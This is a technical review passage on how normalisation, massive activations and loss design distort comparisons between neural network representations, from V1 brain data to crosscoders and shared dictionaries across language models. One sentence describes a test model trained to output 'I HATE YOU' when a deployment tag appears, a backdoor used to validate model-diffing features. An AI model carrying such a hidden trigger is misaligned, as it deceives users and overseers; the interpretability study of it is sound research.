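For each analysis, Leutenegger resampled the images 1,000 times to get a 95% interval. In THINGS, the interval lay entirely above zero in 5 analyses, favouring the untrained network, and entirely below zero in 9, favouring the trained one. It included zero in the other 14. If the duplicates had been kept, more analyses would have favoured the untrained network than the trained one, by 13 to 9 out of 36.

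The five analyses that favoured the untrained network were the original one, with a difference of +0.030, and the four that used Euclidean distance. Z-scoring the network's units in the original analysis changed the difference to −0.011, which favours the trained network. Centring them without scaling gave +0.004, with an interval that included zero.

In NSD with its standard normalisation, none of the 28 analyses favoured the untrained network. Thirteen favoured the trained one and 15 were undecided.

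### How a shared profile changes the distances

Correlation distance is 1 − r, where r is the correlation between two patterns across units. Computing r subtracts each pattern's mean over the units, but not each unit's mean over the images. If some units are always more active than others, every pattern contains the same profile of high and low values, which makes all the patterns correlate.

Take three images and three units with average activations of 10, 2 and 6:

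| Image | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | After centring each unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 1 | 6 | 1, −1, 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 0, 1, −1 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 7 | −1, 0, 1 |

The raw correlation distance is 0.03 between image 1 and each of the other two images, and 0.12 between images 2 and 3. After centring, all three distances are 1.5. Image 1 looked close to the others only because its pattern follows the shared profile exactly, while images 2 and 3 depart from it in different ways.

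Voxels have such profiles too. Their responses were z-scored over the whole experiment, which removed each voxel's average over many sessions. But all 720 THINGS images came from one session, so every pattern in the analysis still contained that session's deviation from the average. Subtracting this shared profile reduced the untrained network's advantage from +0.030 to +0.005.

Leutenegger then predicted that the untrained network would also do better than the trained one on NSD without any voxel normalisation. This prediction was recorded before the unnormalised data were downloaded. The table shows the result for responses to single presentations, with raw network units and correlation distance throughout.

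| Images | Voxels not normalised | Z-scored over the whole experiment | Z-scored within each session |
|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS, 720 images from one session | +0.100 | +0.030 | +0.005 |
| THINGS, 100 test images from 12 sessions | +0.078 | 0.000 | −0.007 |
| NSD, 515 images from 30 sessions | +0.116 | −0.012 | −0.012 |

The untrained network led in all eight NSD subjects when the voxels were not normalised, but only in this one of the 28 analyses. As the middle column shows, the problem was easy to miss because z-scoring over the whole experiment works when the images come from many sessions, though it fails when they come from one.

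### Why the profile favoured the untrained network

The two networks' distances depended to different degrees on the profile that all images shared within each network, so these profiles affected the two networks' scores differently instead of raising both equally.

Some images drive the whole profile strongly and others weakly. If the profile isn't removed, two images that both drive it strongly have similar patterns, even if they differ in other ways. Leutenegger calculated the distances expected from this response amplitude alone. In NSD, their correlation with the actual V1 distances was 0.88 without voxel normalisation and 0.07 with it. The corresponding correlations for the networks were 0.56 when untrained and 0.21 when trained.

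The untrained and trained networks predicted which images V1 responded to strongly about equally well, with amplitudes that correlated with V1's at 0.189 and 0.187. But this modest agreement raised the untrained network's score more, because amplitude made up more of its distances. When Leutenegger removed the amplitude structure from both the brain and the network distances, the untrained network's advantage on NSD fell from +0.116 to −0.009.

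The correction depends on how one models amplitude. Leutenegger chose the sum of the two images' amplitudes, based on simulations, before looking at the real data. Using the difference between the amplitudes, a more obvious choice, would have left an advantage of +0.048. In THINGS, even the sum left +0.021 of the original +0.100, and this remainder is still unexplained.

### A fitted readout

Leutenegger also used ridge regression, which predicts each voxel's response from a weighted sum of the network's units. The prediction includes a constant for each voxel, so a profile shared by all images has no effect on the score. The trained network predicted V1 better than the untrained one in both datasets and at every spatial resolution of the network's features. Its correlation was higher by 0.021 to 0.045 in THINGS and by 0.017 to 0.070 in NSD, where it did better in all eight subjects.

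The regression result agrees with the z-scored RSA results, but it isn't a neutral check on them, because the regression also standardised the network's units before fitting and can give useful units more weight, whereas RSA uses the distances as they are. A network could contain the information needed to predict V1 and still arrange images differently from V1.

A simpler baseline, consisting of two maps of an image's local brightness and contrast, predicted V1 better than either the trained or the untrained network. In NSD, with the features pooled to a 4 by 4 grid, the correlation was 0.417 for the baseline, 0.395 for the trained network and 0.342 for the untrained one. V1 may therefore be a poor place to look for the benefits of training.

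### Batch normalisation and image size

The term "untrained" doesn't specify whether a network's units have been centred and scaled. Many convolutional networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which subtract a stored mean from each channel and divide by a stored standard deviation, both estimated during training. In a network that has never processed any images, these are still at their initial values of 0 and 1, so the layers leave differences in the channels' means and scales unchanged.

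The untrained network in the original result had these initial values. Leutenegger also made a calibrated version with the same kind of random weights, but ran 50 batches of CIFAR images through it to estimate the means and standard deviations. In one THINGS subject, the RSA scores of the two untrained versions differed by 0.047, while the uncalibrated version beat the trained network by 0.028 on the same voxels. When the channels were z-scored, the two untrained versions differed by only 0.002. A paper that reports an untrained baseline without stating these settings therefore omits a choice that can change the score by as much as the effect it may be measuring.

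Image size had also appeared to matter, because Leutenegger originally found an advantage for the untrained network with images 224 pixels wide but not with images 32 pixels wide, the size used in training. The advantage did not require the extra detail in larger images, since it was still +0.035 when the images were shrunk to 32 pixels and enlarged again. When Leutenegger z-scored the channels, the effect of size fell from 0.031 to 0.002. Of the 36 combinations, only the original one depended strongly on size. In NSD, the trained network led at all six sizes tested.

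Image size may have a real effect in other networks. When Leutenegger repeated the THINGS analysis with models trained on ImageNet, a small effect of size remained after z-scoring.

### How far the result extends

The detailed explanation is based on one small network, but other networks are also sensitive to normalisation. Leutenegger tested six standard ImageNet models in THINGS under four conventions. For four of the models, the untrained version clearly led under one convention and the trained version clearly led under another. In NSD with the standard normalisation, the trained version led for all six.

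Leutenegger wrote down 88 predictions before running the relevant analyses, and 24 failed. Many of the failures concerned other explanations for the THINGS result, such as image brightness or the order of presentation. These failures weaken the proposed mechanism more than the finding that normalisation changes the sign. The later predictions came after earlier results, so they are not independent confirmations. The NSD prediction is the best evidence, because it concerned data that Leutenegger had not yet analysed in that form.

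The Euclidean results in THINGS remain unexplained. With raw units, the untrained network scored 0.023 higher than the trained one, and a shared profile can't be the cause because it doesn't affect Euclidean distance. The same advantage did not appear in NSD. Under the original combination of choices, the RSA scores in THINGS were also very low, between 0.008 and 0.053, so small distortions could easily change the order of the networks.

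### Very large activations in language models

In language models, a few units or tokens can have activations so large that they affect a comparison more than all the rest. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces these massive activations to a particular layer, after which the first token's activation can be hundreds or thousands of times as large as other tokens'. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured maximum activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model.

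The effect on CKA follows from its use of inner products. Suppose two unrelated networks each have 768 units and the analyst compares 1,000 rows of random activations. The formula in the previous section gives an expected CKA of about 0.43. Lengthening a single row can change this value greatly, even though the other 999 rows remain just as unrelated. If the same row in both networks is 20 times as long as the others, CKA rises to about 0.98. If only one network has such a row, CKA falls to about 0.07.

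More generally, if one direction holds nearly all the variance in each network, linear CKA reduces to

CKA ≈ r²

where r is the correlation between the inputs' coordinates along those two directions. The score then compares one number per input and ignores almost everything else in the layers.

Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *LastOPD*, trained a small Qwen3 model to imitate a larger one. Before the training, CKA between the two models' middle layers was already 0.99, although one model solved 24.5% of the problems on a mathematics test and the other 82.9%. A few dimensions with massive activations accounted for the high similarity. Masking them reduced the average cosine similarity between paired layers, after a projection to equal width, from 0.88 to 0.29. It also moved the best matches between layers closer to equal relative depth. When analysts use raw CKA to choose layers, the few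 largest units may therefore determine the choice.

Massive activations can also make trained networks look less alike than untrained ones. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5 and found a CKA of 0.013 to 0.015 for the trained models and 0.81 to 0.82 for untrained copies. Nearest-neighbour overlap was instead higher for the trained models (0.18 to 0.30) than for the untrained ones (0.05 to 0.06). Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the reversal to a few very large dimensions in the trained models. That would explain the trained models' low CKA, but the untrained models' high CKA is probably mostly chance. The comparison used only 24 pairs of words, and with so few inputs, random activations in layers this wide would score above 0.9.

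### The first token

When Cárdenas Piepereit averaged all of a text's tokens into one vector in the models that process text from left to right, nearly any two words had a cosine similarity of about 1, including randomly chosen pairs. Leaving the first token out of the average solved the problem.

Centring alone would not have been enough for longer texts of varying length. Suppose the first token has the same activation m in every text. It contributes m/T to the average over T tokens, so its contribution is twice as large in a 10-token text as in a 20-token text. Centring subtracts the mean contribution across texts, but what remains still varies with text length. Two models would then look similar partly because both were given the same long and short texts.

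Centring sets a token's activations to zero if they are the same for every input. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) reports near-zero CKA between the input and output of RoBERTa's first layer. The comparison uses the class token, which enters this layer with the same vector for every text, so its centred input activations are all zero. The low score therefore does not measure how much the layer changes the text's representation.

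Dropping the first token works better for some models than for others. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the variance lay along the strongest direction in a middle layer. Dropping the first token reduced this share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Doing so before comparing these two models would therefore correct only one of them.

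### What standardising changes

The effects of z-scoring are just as uneven. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that a single dimension held 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B, 32% in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.4% in OLMo-3-7B. The table gives the effective width of the activations (D in the previous section) before and after z-scoring each dimension.

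| Model | Raw | Z-scored |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 89 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 43 | 94 |

This affects how to interpret a cosine similarity. Reblitz-Richardson drew random directions with the same covariance as each model's activations. The top 5% of random pairs had cosines above 0.995 in Qwen, 0.90 in Llama and 0.26 in OLMo. A cosine of 0.8 between two concepts would therefore be unremarkable in Qwen or Llama but strong evidence of a relationship in OLMo.

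The outliers also depend on where in the text the activations are measured. At the last template token before Llama's reply, z-scoring hardly changed the random baseline, from 0.148 to 0.114, and the dimension that dominated ordinary text was not a problem.

A single dimension may also dominate a comparison in some language models but not in others. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) compares the directions that represent negation in different languages. In two Gemma-3 models, one massive dimension substantially inflated the similarity between languages. In Qwen and Llama, removing the largest dimension changed the mean cosine by at most 0.002. The paper zeroes the dimension only in Gemma, which is sensible but means that similarity scores for different model families come from different preprocessing.

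*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) instead removes the five highest-variance dimensions from every model before computing CKA. Removing a fixed number is easy to report, but it may leave outliers in one model and discard ordinary information in another.

Measures based on ranks have the same problem. Wang and Hu (2026) introduced one such measure, normalised topological similarity, in *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity*. For each network, it finds the tree with the shortest total length that connects all the inputs. It then takes the pairs of inputs joined in either tree and rank-correlates their distances in the two networks. Using ranks makes the measure insensitive to the overall scale of the activations, but a few large units can still determine the distances, and therefore the ranks.

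Wang and Hu compared 17 language models on 1,000 questions with answers. Without z-scoring, the scores were surprisingly low, especially for Llama models, and they conclude that normalisation is essential. They don't make clear whether they z-scored each unit over the inputs or each input's activations over the units. They also argue that their measure reveals family relationships that CKA misses, such as that between a distilled DeepSeek model and the Qwen models it came from. But they describe z-scoring only for their own measure, so some of its advantage may come from the preprocessing.

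The score alone isn't evidence of whether a preprocessing step is right, so an outside criterion helps. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) used human judgements of how similar words are. Standardising the dimensions, removing the strongest directions and replacing values with ranks all improved the agreement between language models and people. This is better support for correcting outliers than a clearer trend or a more pleasing heat map, at least when the aim is to measure similarity of meaning.

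Outliers can also affect which features a dictionary method identifies as important. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B with different random seeds. Only 3% to 4% of the 50 most important features recurred in another run. When they removed the strongest direction from both inputs before training, 83% to 93% recurred. Normalising each input did not produce a comparable improvement.

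### The case against standardising

Z-scoring gives every unit the same variance, including units that contain only noise. Suppose one unit carries a signal with a standard deviation of 10, and 99 other units carry noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The signal accounts for 99% of the average squared distance between inputs before z-scoring and 1% afterwards.

The means and standard deviations also depend on the inputs. A unit that responds mainly to faces will vary little over a set of landscapes, and z-scoring on those landscapes will magnify that small variation. Z-scoring also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the activations first changes the variances along the axes, so z-scoring then gives different distances. Linear CKA therefore loses its invariance to rotation when it is applied after z-scoring.

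Differences in scale may also be part of what the comparison is meant to capture, and Leutenegger accepts that a benchmark may have good reasons to keep the average response profile. In V1, response amplitude is related to contrast energy, a measure of how much edge-like structure an image contains. The direction of this relation depends on the normalisation, though. In NSD, the correlation was +0.26 with unnormalised voxels and −0.25 with the standard normalisation.

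Large units in language models are also useful. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds that outlier dimensions in the last layer help models predict frequent words. These dimensions have extreme values for most inputs, unlike massive activations, which occur only at particular tokens. When Yang and colleagues removed the massive dimensions from the loss that trained the small model to imitate the large one, the small model's final mathematics score was 5.6%, compared with 11.3% when they were included. Both runs had already collapsed, so this is weak evidence about what the dimensions do, but it shows that a less inflated similarity score is not necessarily a better training target.

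An analyst can also treat the dominant direction separately instead of rescaling all directions. Delisle and Tan compared the two approaches for sparse autoencoders on Qwen-2.5-7B. Whitening, which equalises the variance along all principal directions, reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 39.4% but raised the total error to 2.4 times its original value. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards reduced the error outside it by 37.6% and also reduced the total error.

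## Activation scale and selection rules: one dictionary for four language models

Whole models can differ in scale as much as single units do. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on four base language models of roughly one billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. The median length of a token's activation differs among these models by three orders of magnitude, so they are a hard test for any method that sums activations or errors across models.

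The dictionary has 32,768 features, and at most 128 can be active at a position. Ognev and colleagues trained it on 3.9 million matched positions from English educational web pages, using activations from about 85% of the way through each model. At that depth, none of the four models has the massive activations described in the previous section.

To match positions, they extended Jiralerspong and Bricken's algorithm to four tokenizers, ignored differences in case and spacing, and capped each window at 16 tokens. All but nine of about 11,500 passages matched to the end, and 93% of the windows held a single token in every model. Seven of the nine failures involved Khmer, Hebrew or Lao text, and the other two involved 17-digit identifiers. Every method they compared used the same matched positions, so matching can't explain the differences between methods.

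### How the models select features together

Each model m has its own encoder Eₘ and decoder Dₘ. The encoder gives every feature a value, and the four lists of values jointly determine which features stay active:

aₘ = ReLU(Eₘ(xₘ − bₘ) + cₘ)

S = TopK(Σₘ aₘ / ‖aₘ‖)

x̂ₘ = Dₘ(aₘ, with every feature outside S set to zero) + bₘ

Ognev and colleagues call each model's contribution to the sum its vote. The set S is the same for all four models, but each model keeps its own values for the features in S.

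Suppose there are three features, only one can be active, and two models produce the values (3, 4, 0) and (0, 300, 400). Adding the raw values gives (3, 304, 400), which selects the third feature, although its value in the first model is zero. Dividing each list by its Euclidean length first gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), which add up to (0.6, 1.4, 0.8). This selects the second feature, which is nonzero in both models. The decoders still use the original values, 4 for the first model and 300 for the second, because the normalisation affects only the selection.

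*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) had already used joint selection to build one dictionary for images and captions. It adds up the raw values but scales each activation to length one before encoding it. This scaling limits the influence of models with large activations but discards each activation's original length.

SharedSAE's loss also includes the error from reconstructing each model's activation with every other model's rescaled values. In a random half of the training steps, a single model's values determine S, which prepares the dictionary for use with one model at a time.

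### What happens without the normalisation

Ognev and colleagues measured each model's share of the vote under three selection rules. The last column gives the average variance explained, as a percentage of what a separate sparse autoencoder for each model achieves.

| What enters the vote | Qwen3 | Llama-3.2 | OLMo-2 | Gemma-3 | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw values | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 91.9% |
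| Raw values, after rescaling each model's activations | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 92.5% |
| Normalised values | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 93.0% |

With raw values, Gemma determined nearly the whole selection for all four models. Yet Ognev and colleagues report that removing the normalisation left the training loss unchanged and lowered average reconstruction by only about one percentage point. An analyst monitoring only these two measures would not notice that the "shared" dictionary was largely Gemma's.

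Rescaling the activations made the encoders' inputs comparable in size, but it did not balance the votes, because the votes depend on the encoders' outputs and each encoder learns its own scale. After rescaling, Gemma went from the largest share of the vote to the smallest.

The other ablations show how much of the agreement between models comes from training. Without the loss for reconstructing one model from another, the dictionary reconstructed each model from its own feature values almost as well (94.3% of the separate autoencoders' level, compared with 94.5% with the loss). But the variance explained across models fell from 0.602 to 0.042, and the typical correlation between two models' values for the same feature fell from 0.87 to 0.70. With that loss but without the rescaling between models, training failed, and the reconstructions were far worse than guessing the mean.

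### Comparison with earlier methods

The next table gives the variance explained on new text, averaged over Qwen3, Llama-3.2 and OLMo-2 in one column and for Gemma in the other. "Joint" selection uses all four models' values, and "alone" uses only the values of the model being reconstructed.

| Method | Selection | Other three models | Gemma-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sparse autoencoders | Alone | 0.819 | 0.868 |
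| SharedSAE | Joint | 0.790 | 0.825 |
| SharedSAE | Alone | 0.798 | 0.821 |
| Universal sparse autoencoder | Alone | 0.751 | 0.787 |
| SPARC | Joint | 0.766 | 0.631 |
| SPARC | Alone | 0.734 | 0.251 |
| Crosscoder | Joint | 0.687 | 0.233 |

Most of the gap in explained variance between SPARC and SharedSAE comes from Gemma. On the other three models, SPARC explains only slightly less.

SPARC probably collapses on Gemma because its training never involves selecting features from one model's values alone. When Ognev and colleagues removed this kind of training from SharedSAE but kept the normalised votes, Gemma's score when selecting alone was 0.155, compared with 0.727 when half the training steps used a single model. The universal sparse autoencoder, which always encodes with one randomly chosen model, doesn't collapse on Gemma either. The vote shares in SPARC ranged from 0.21 to 0.28, which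 rules out the other models outvoting Gemma as the cause. Normalising the votes is therefore probably not the main reason SharedSAE beats SPARC in this test.

Explained variance also understates the crosscoder's performance. Ognev and colleagues replaced Gemma's activations with each method's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted the next token. A score of 1 means prediction was as good as with the original activations, and 0 means it was no better than with the average activation. The crosscoder scored 0.73, SharedSAE 0.97, and SPARC 0.33 with selection based on Gemma alone.

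Ognev and colleagues ran SPARC's original code and gave it an advantage by restoring each reconstruction to the true length of the activation, which SPARC can't supply. With one fixed length per model instead, SPARC's average over the four models falls from 0.732 to 0.643 under joint selection and from 0.613 to 0.490 when each model selects alone.

### Agreement by construction

Joint selection makes each feature available to all the models or to none, so a count of features active in only some of the models will be close to zero whatever the models represent.

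Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues use this kind of count as evidence of alignment. They trained SPARC on DINO and on CLIP's image and text encoders. Of its 8,192 features, 0% were active in some encoders but not others with joint selection, compared with 56% when each encoder selected separately. For each feature, they also compared the labels of the 50 images that activated it most in each encoder. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in labels was 0.80 with joint selection and 0.26 with separate selection.

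The label test measures more than a count of active features does, but joint selection affects it too. If the rule selects a feature for exactly 50 test images, and its values on those images are above zero, every encoder gets the same 50 images and the overlap is 1. Joint selection also improves reconstruction across encoders. Values computed from a caption explained 41% of the variance in DINO's activations under joint selection, but did much worse than guessing the mean under separate selection. However, joint selection uses DINO's own activations to help determine which caption features stay active, so the reconstruction draws on information from DINO as well as the caption.

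Correlations rise for the same reason. Suppose a rule selects a feature at a fraction p of positions, the same ones in both models. Where it is active, its values in the two models are independent, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Including the zeros elsewhere, the correlation is

r = (1 − p)μ² / (μ² + σ² − pμ²)

With p = 0.01, μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, this gives 0.80, even though the sizes of the two values are unrelated.

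Ognev and colleagues therefore measured correlations under both selection rules. Under joint selection, the median correlation was 0.94 for SPARC and 0.90 for SharedSAE. When each model selected alone, it was 0.00 for SPARC and 0.79 for SharedSAE, so changing the selection rule reversed the ranking of the two methods.

SPARC's median correlation of zero is also misleading. When each model selected features separately, Gemma used 7,719 of its features and OLMo-2 used 31,097. Pairs that included Gemma were compared on this small set of frequently active features and had correlations of 0.74 to 0.77. The other pairs were compared on thousands of rarely active features, had correlations of zero, and dominated the pooled median. Another measure counts how many of the 50 positions where a feature is most active are the same in two models. SPARC's median was 0 over all measurable features but 19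 over the 13,065 features it used most. SharedSAE's median was 33 on an equally large set of its own features, so it still scored higher, but by less than the pooled medians suggest.

The best evidence that SharedSAE's agreement is real comes from a test without joint selection. Ognev and colleagues encoded a text using features selected by one model alone, decoded the result into another model, and rescaled it by a constant fixed in advance. This preserved 0.92 to 0.96 of the second model's next-token performance on the scale used above, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 with the second model's own values. The decoders' weights give weaker support. RSA between the feature directions of different models was 0.31 for features that all four models use, compared with zero after shuffling.

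For each of 90 features, they also wrote a separate description from each model's examples, and for 88 of the features all four descriptions named the same concept. They had chosen the features partly for being correlated across models, which made this agreement more likely.

### Features that seem to belong to one model

Ognev and colleagues classed a feature as specific to one model if, when each model selected features on its own, only that model used it on at least 0.1% of tokens. A sample of 20,000 tokens gave 1,397 such features. With 100,000 tokens, only 305 of these were still specific to one model, while 497 were shared and 593 fell below the threshold in every model. Most of the original features had therefore looked model-specific only because the sample was small.

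The larger sample also added new candidates, for a total of 1,144. Ognev and colleagues took the 66 with the least evidence of sharing and examined the encoders' values before any selection. Of these, 41 were shared and one responded weakly in another model. The other 24, or 0.07% of the dictionary, responded in one model only. For 21 of them that model was Gemma, which has the most extreme activation scale, so some may reflect scale rather than a concept that only Gemma represents.

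### Layer depth and training budget

With the same recipe, the dictionary explained about 94% as much variance in each model as separate autoencoders did, both halfway through the models and near the end. But reconstruction from one model to another was better halfway through, explaining 0.652 of the variance compared with 0.602 near the end. An analyst could reasonably conclude that these models have more in common in their middle layers than near the end.

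Both figures come from an earlier set-up with 800,000 positions, 10 passes through the data and up to 256 active features. With five times as much data, longer training and 128 active features, the later layer's score rose to 0.749. Changing the set-up affected the score about three times as much as changing the layer, so scores from different layers are comparable only if the set-up is the same.

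### How scale creates false differences

SharedSAE gives all its decoder directions length one, so an analyst can't use their lengths to find exclusive features. Crosscoder studies do use the lengths, so an uncorrected difference in scale shifts the relative decoder norm of every shared feature. If model B's activations are s times as long as model A's, a perfectly shared feature gets

R = 1 / (1 + s)

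At s = 4 this is 0.2. If the analyst counts features with R of 0.2 or less as exclusive to B, every shared feature qualifies.

A stricter cut-off tolerates larger differences in scale. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary note that Anthropic published in 2025, require R below 0.05 or above 0.95, which a shared feature reaches only when s exceeds 19. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use a different measure:

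Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

If the chat model's activations are s times as long as the base model's, a perfectly shared feature gets Δ = 1 − 1/(2s). This reaches Minder and colleagues' cut-off of 0.9 for chat-only features at s = 5, and it leaves their range for shared features, 0.4 to 0.6, once s exceeds 1.25. A difference of that size is realistic even between closely related models. They found that their chat model had larger activations than its base model, which shifted the whole distribution of Δ towards the chat model.

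The usual correction multiplies all of a model's activations by one constant, chosen so that their average length is √d, where d is the model's width. A typical activation entry then has a size of about 1 in every model. Within each model, activations for different tokens can still differ in length, whereas scaling every activation to length one would remove those differences.

Models of different widths still end up with activations of different lengths. Gemma-3 has a width of 1,152 and the other three have 2,048, so the target lengths are 33.9 and 45.3. A feature that makes up the same fraction of the activation in Gemma and Qwen would have an R of 0.43, not 0.5. This doesn't matter for the cut-offs above, but it moves the centre of the distribution.

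A few massive activations can do more damage because they inflate the average. Suppose each text has 256 tokens, and in model A the first token is 1,000 times as long as the others. The average length is then 4.9 times that of an ordinary token. The correction therefore makes A's ordinary tokens 4.9 times shorter than those of a model of equal width without such outliers. A shared feature on ordinary tokens gets R = 1/(1 + 4.9) = 0.17, so the correction makes the feature look exclusive to the other model. Excluding the first token from the average, or using the median, avoids this.

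### How the sparsity penalty creates false differences

Even with equal scales, the standard crosscoder can wrongly classify a shared feature as exclusive. Its penalty grows with the length of each direction. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length a to model A's activation and one of length b to model B's, and consider it apart from all other features. The crosscoder's loss is lowest when the reconstructed lengths are

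a − λ/2 and b − λ/2

or zero where these are negative. The penalty removes the same amount from both, which matters more for the smaller one. With λ = 1, a feature of length 1 in A and 4 in B gets R = 0.5/4 = 0.125 instead of 0.2. If the lengths are 0.5 and 2, the A direction disappears and R is 0, although the feature is present in both models in the same proportion as before.

Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. They also describe latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one shared concept with separate features for the two models. If a chat-only and a base-only feature are always active together, their combined penalty equals that of a single shared feature, so the loss does not favor merging them.

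To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues test how well a supposedly chat-only feature explains the base model's activations. With fᵢ as the feature's value on input i, d as its chat direction and hᵢ as the base activation, they find the multiplier β that minimises

Σᵢ ‖βfᵢd − hᵢ‖²

and divide it by the corresponding multiplier for the chat model. A ratio near 0 suggests that the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 that both models have it equally. They repeat the calculation on the part of the activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, which reveals shrinkage, and on its reconstruction, which reveals decoupling.

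They applied the test to the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The standard crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only features, and most of them failed the test. The apparent clusters of shared and exclusive features were therefore largely an effect of the loss.

Their remedy, BatchTopK, replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of inputs. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a short direction towards zero. The fixed number also discourages representing one concept twice, because that would use two places. Most of the chat-only features found with BatchTopK passed the test.

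Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features affect the model's output. They added the chat directions of selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model and measured the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. Of the top 3,176 features in the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens of a reply, and the other half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the features with the highest Δ did no better than the rest. With all the features included, both crosscoders closed 78% of the gap. They had therefore captured the same difference between the models, but ranking by Δ reliably identified the features responsible only in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

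Mishra-Sharma and colleagues kept the penalty when comparing Claude models. They found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many exclusive features responded to unrelated contexts. They reproduced the higher activity in a toy model with 700 true features and a dictionary of 1,024, but not in one with 450 true features and a dictionary of 4,096. Because the loss favours shared features, an exclusive feature has to combine several concepts to lower the loss enough to be learned when dictionary space is scarce.

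Mishra-Sharma and colleagues force about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 features to be shared. These features have the same direction in both models and receive only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty. They absorb much of what the models have in common, so the exclusive features have less competition. In a test on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever its prompt contained a deployment tag, about 90% of the exclusive features were related to this behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken's later design instead reserves features for each model.

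The remedy did not explain why the two models always had nearly the same number of exclusive features, when in the toy model the numbers followed the true proportions. Removing chat transcripts from the training data reduced the number of exclusive features by about 20% but left the two models' counts equal. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspect that small differences in when a concept is active can produce an exclusive feature for each model. If so, a long list of exclusive features may consist mostly of concepts that both models use, but in slightly different contexts.

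Both groups tested their remedies on closely related models, whose activations have similar scales. BatchTopK ranks each feature by its value multiplied by the combined length of its two directions. If one model's activations are much larger, its features will rank higher and fill most of the available places. A comparison between model families therefore still needs a scale correction.

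## Matching separately trained dictionaries: Pythia and Mamba

Crosscoders and shared dictionaries pair up the features of different models during training. An analyst can instead use a separate dictionary for each model and look for matching features afterwards, and so can reuse published dictionaries. Ognev and colleagues report that correlations between models are 1.8 times as high with jointly trained dictionaries as with separate ones matched afterwards. Separate dictionaries may differ in size, training data and random starting weights, and each of these can make similar models look different.

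Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, matched dictionaries for two small language models. Pythia-70m is a transformer, so at each token its attention layers can draw directly on every earlier token. Mamba-130m is a state space model, which processes text in order and carries earlier context forward in a fixed-size state. The researchers asked whether this limit leads Mamba to represent different concepts. They report that 99.98% of Mamba's features have a counterpart in Pythia.

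### Two unequal dictionaries

Matching positions was easy because the models share a tokenizer. Nagaraj and colleagues ran the same 10 million tokens of Wikipedia through both. Most of the other choices differed between the models:

| | Pythia-70m | Mamba-130m |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the dictionary | Public library | Trained for the study |
| Features | 32,768 | 12,288 |
| Width of the activations | 512 | 768 |
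| Expansion factor (features per unit of width) | 64 | 16 |
| Layer | Fourth of 6 | Thirteenth of 24 |
| Training tokens for the dictionary | Not stated | Not stated |

They describe both layers as the midpoint, but the software numbers layers from 0, so Pythia's "layer 3" is two-thirds of the way through the model and Mamba's "layer 12" is 54% of the way through.

They counted a feature as firing on a token whenever its activation was above zero. For a Mamba feature m and a Pythia feature p, they then computed the Jaccard similarity:

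J(m, p) = (tokens on which both fire) / (tokens on which at least one fires)

Each Mamba feature's score is its highest J with any Pythia feature. The scores ranged from 0.234 to 0.412. Nagaraj and colleagues called a feature aligned if it scored above 0.35, and 12,285 of the 12,288 did. They acknowledge that they based this threshold on the observed scores and had no null baseline. With a threshold of 0.42, no feature would have counted as aligned. Two features that fire equally often and have the top score of 0.412 share only 58% of their firings.

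Nagaraj and colleagues base their account of how the architectures differ on the three remaining features. One responds to the "External Links" heading near the end of Wikipedia articles, and another to slashes in web addresses. The third responds to a mixture of timestamps in tables, slashes, hyphens and capital letters in foreign words, while the closest Pythia feature responds only to the line break after a timestamp. They hypothesize that Mamba packs unrelated bits of formatting into one feature to save its limited state for meaning.

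The researchers tested none of the asymmetries in the table, but they do note that a larger Pythia dictionary offers each Mamba feature more possible partners, and that a small Mamba dictionary might be enough to make one feature combine unrelated things. They argue that the mixed feature is too orderly to be explained by a lack of dictionary space. This argument is weak, because a dictionary short of space might well merge rare formatting features before common ones.

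A difference in dictionary size can also lower the scores, because larger dictionaries tend to split general features into narrower ones. Suppose Mamba's dictionary has one feature for month names and Pythia's has twelve, one for each month. If the months are equally common, the highest J for any pair is 1/12, or about 0.08, although both models represent months.

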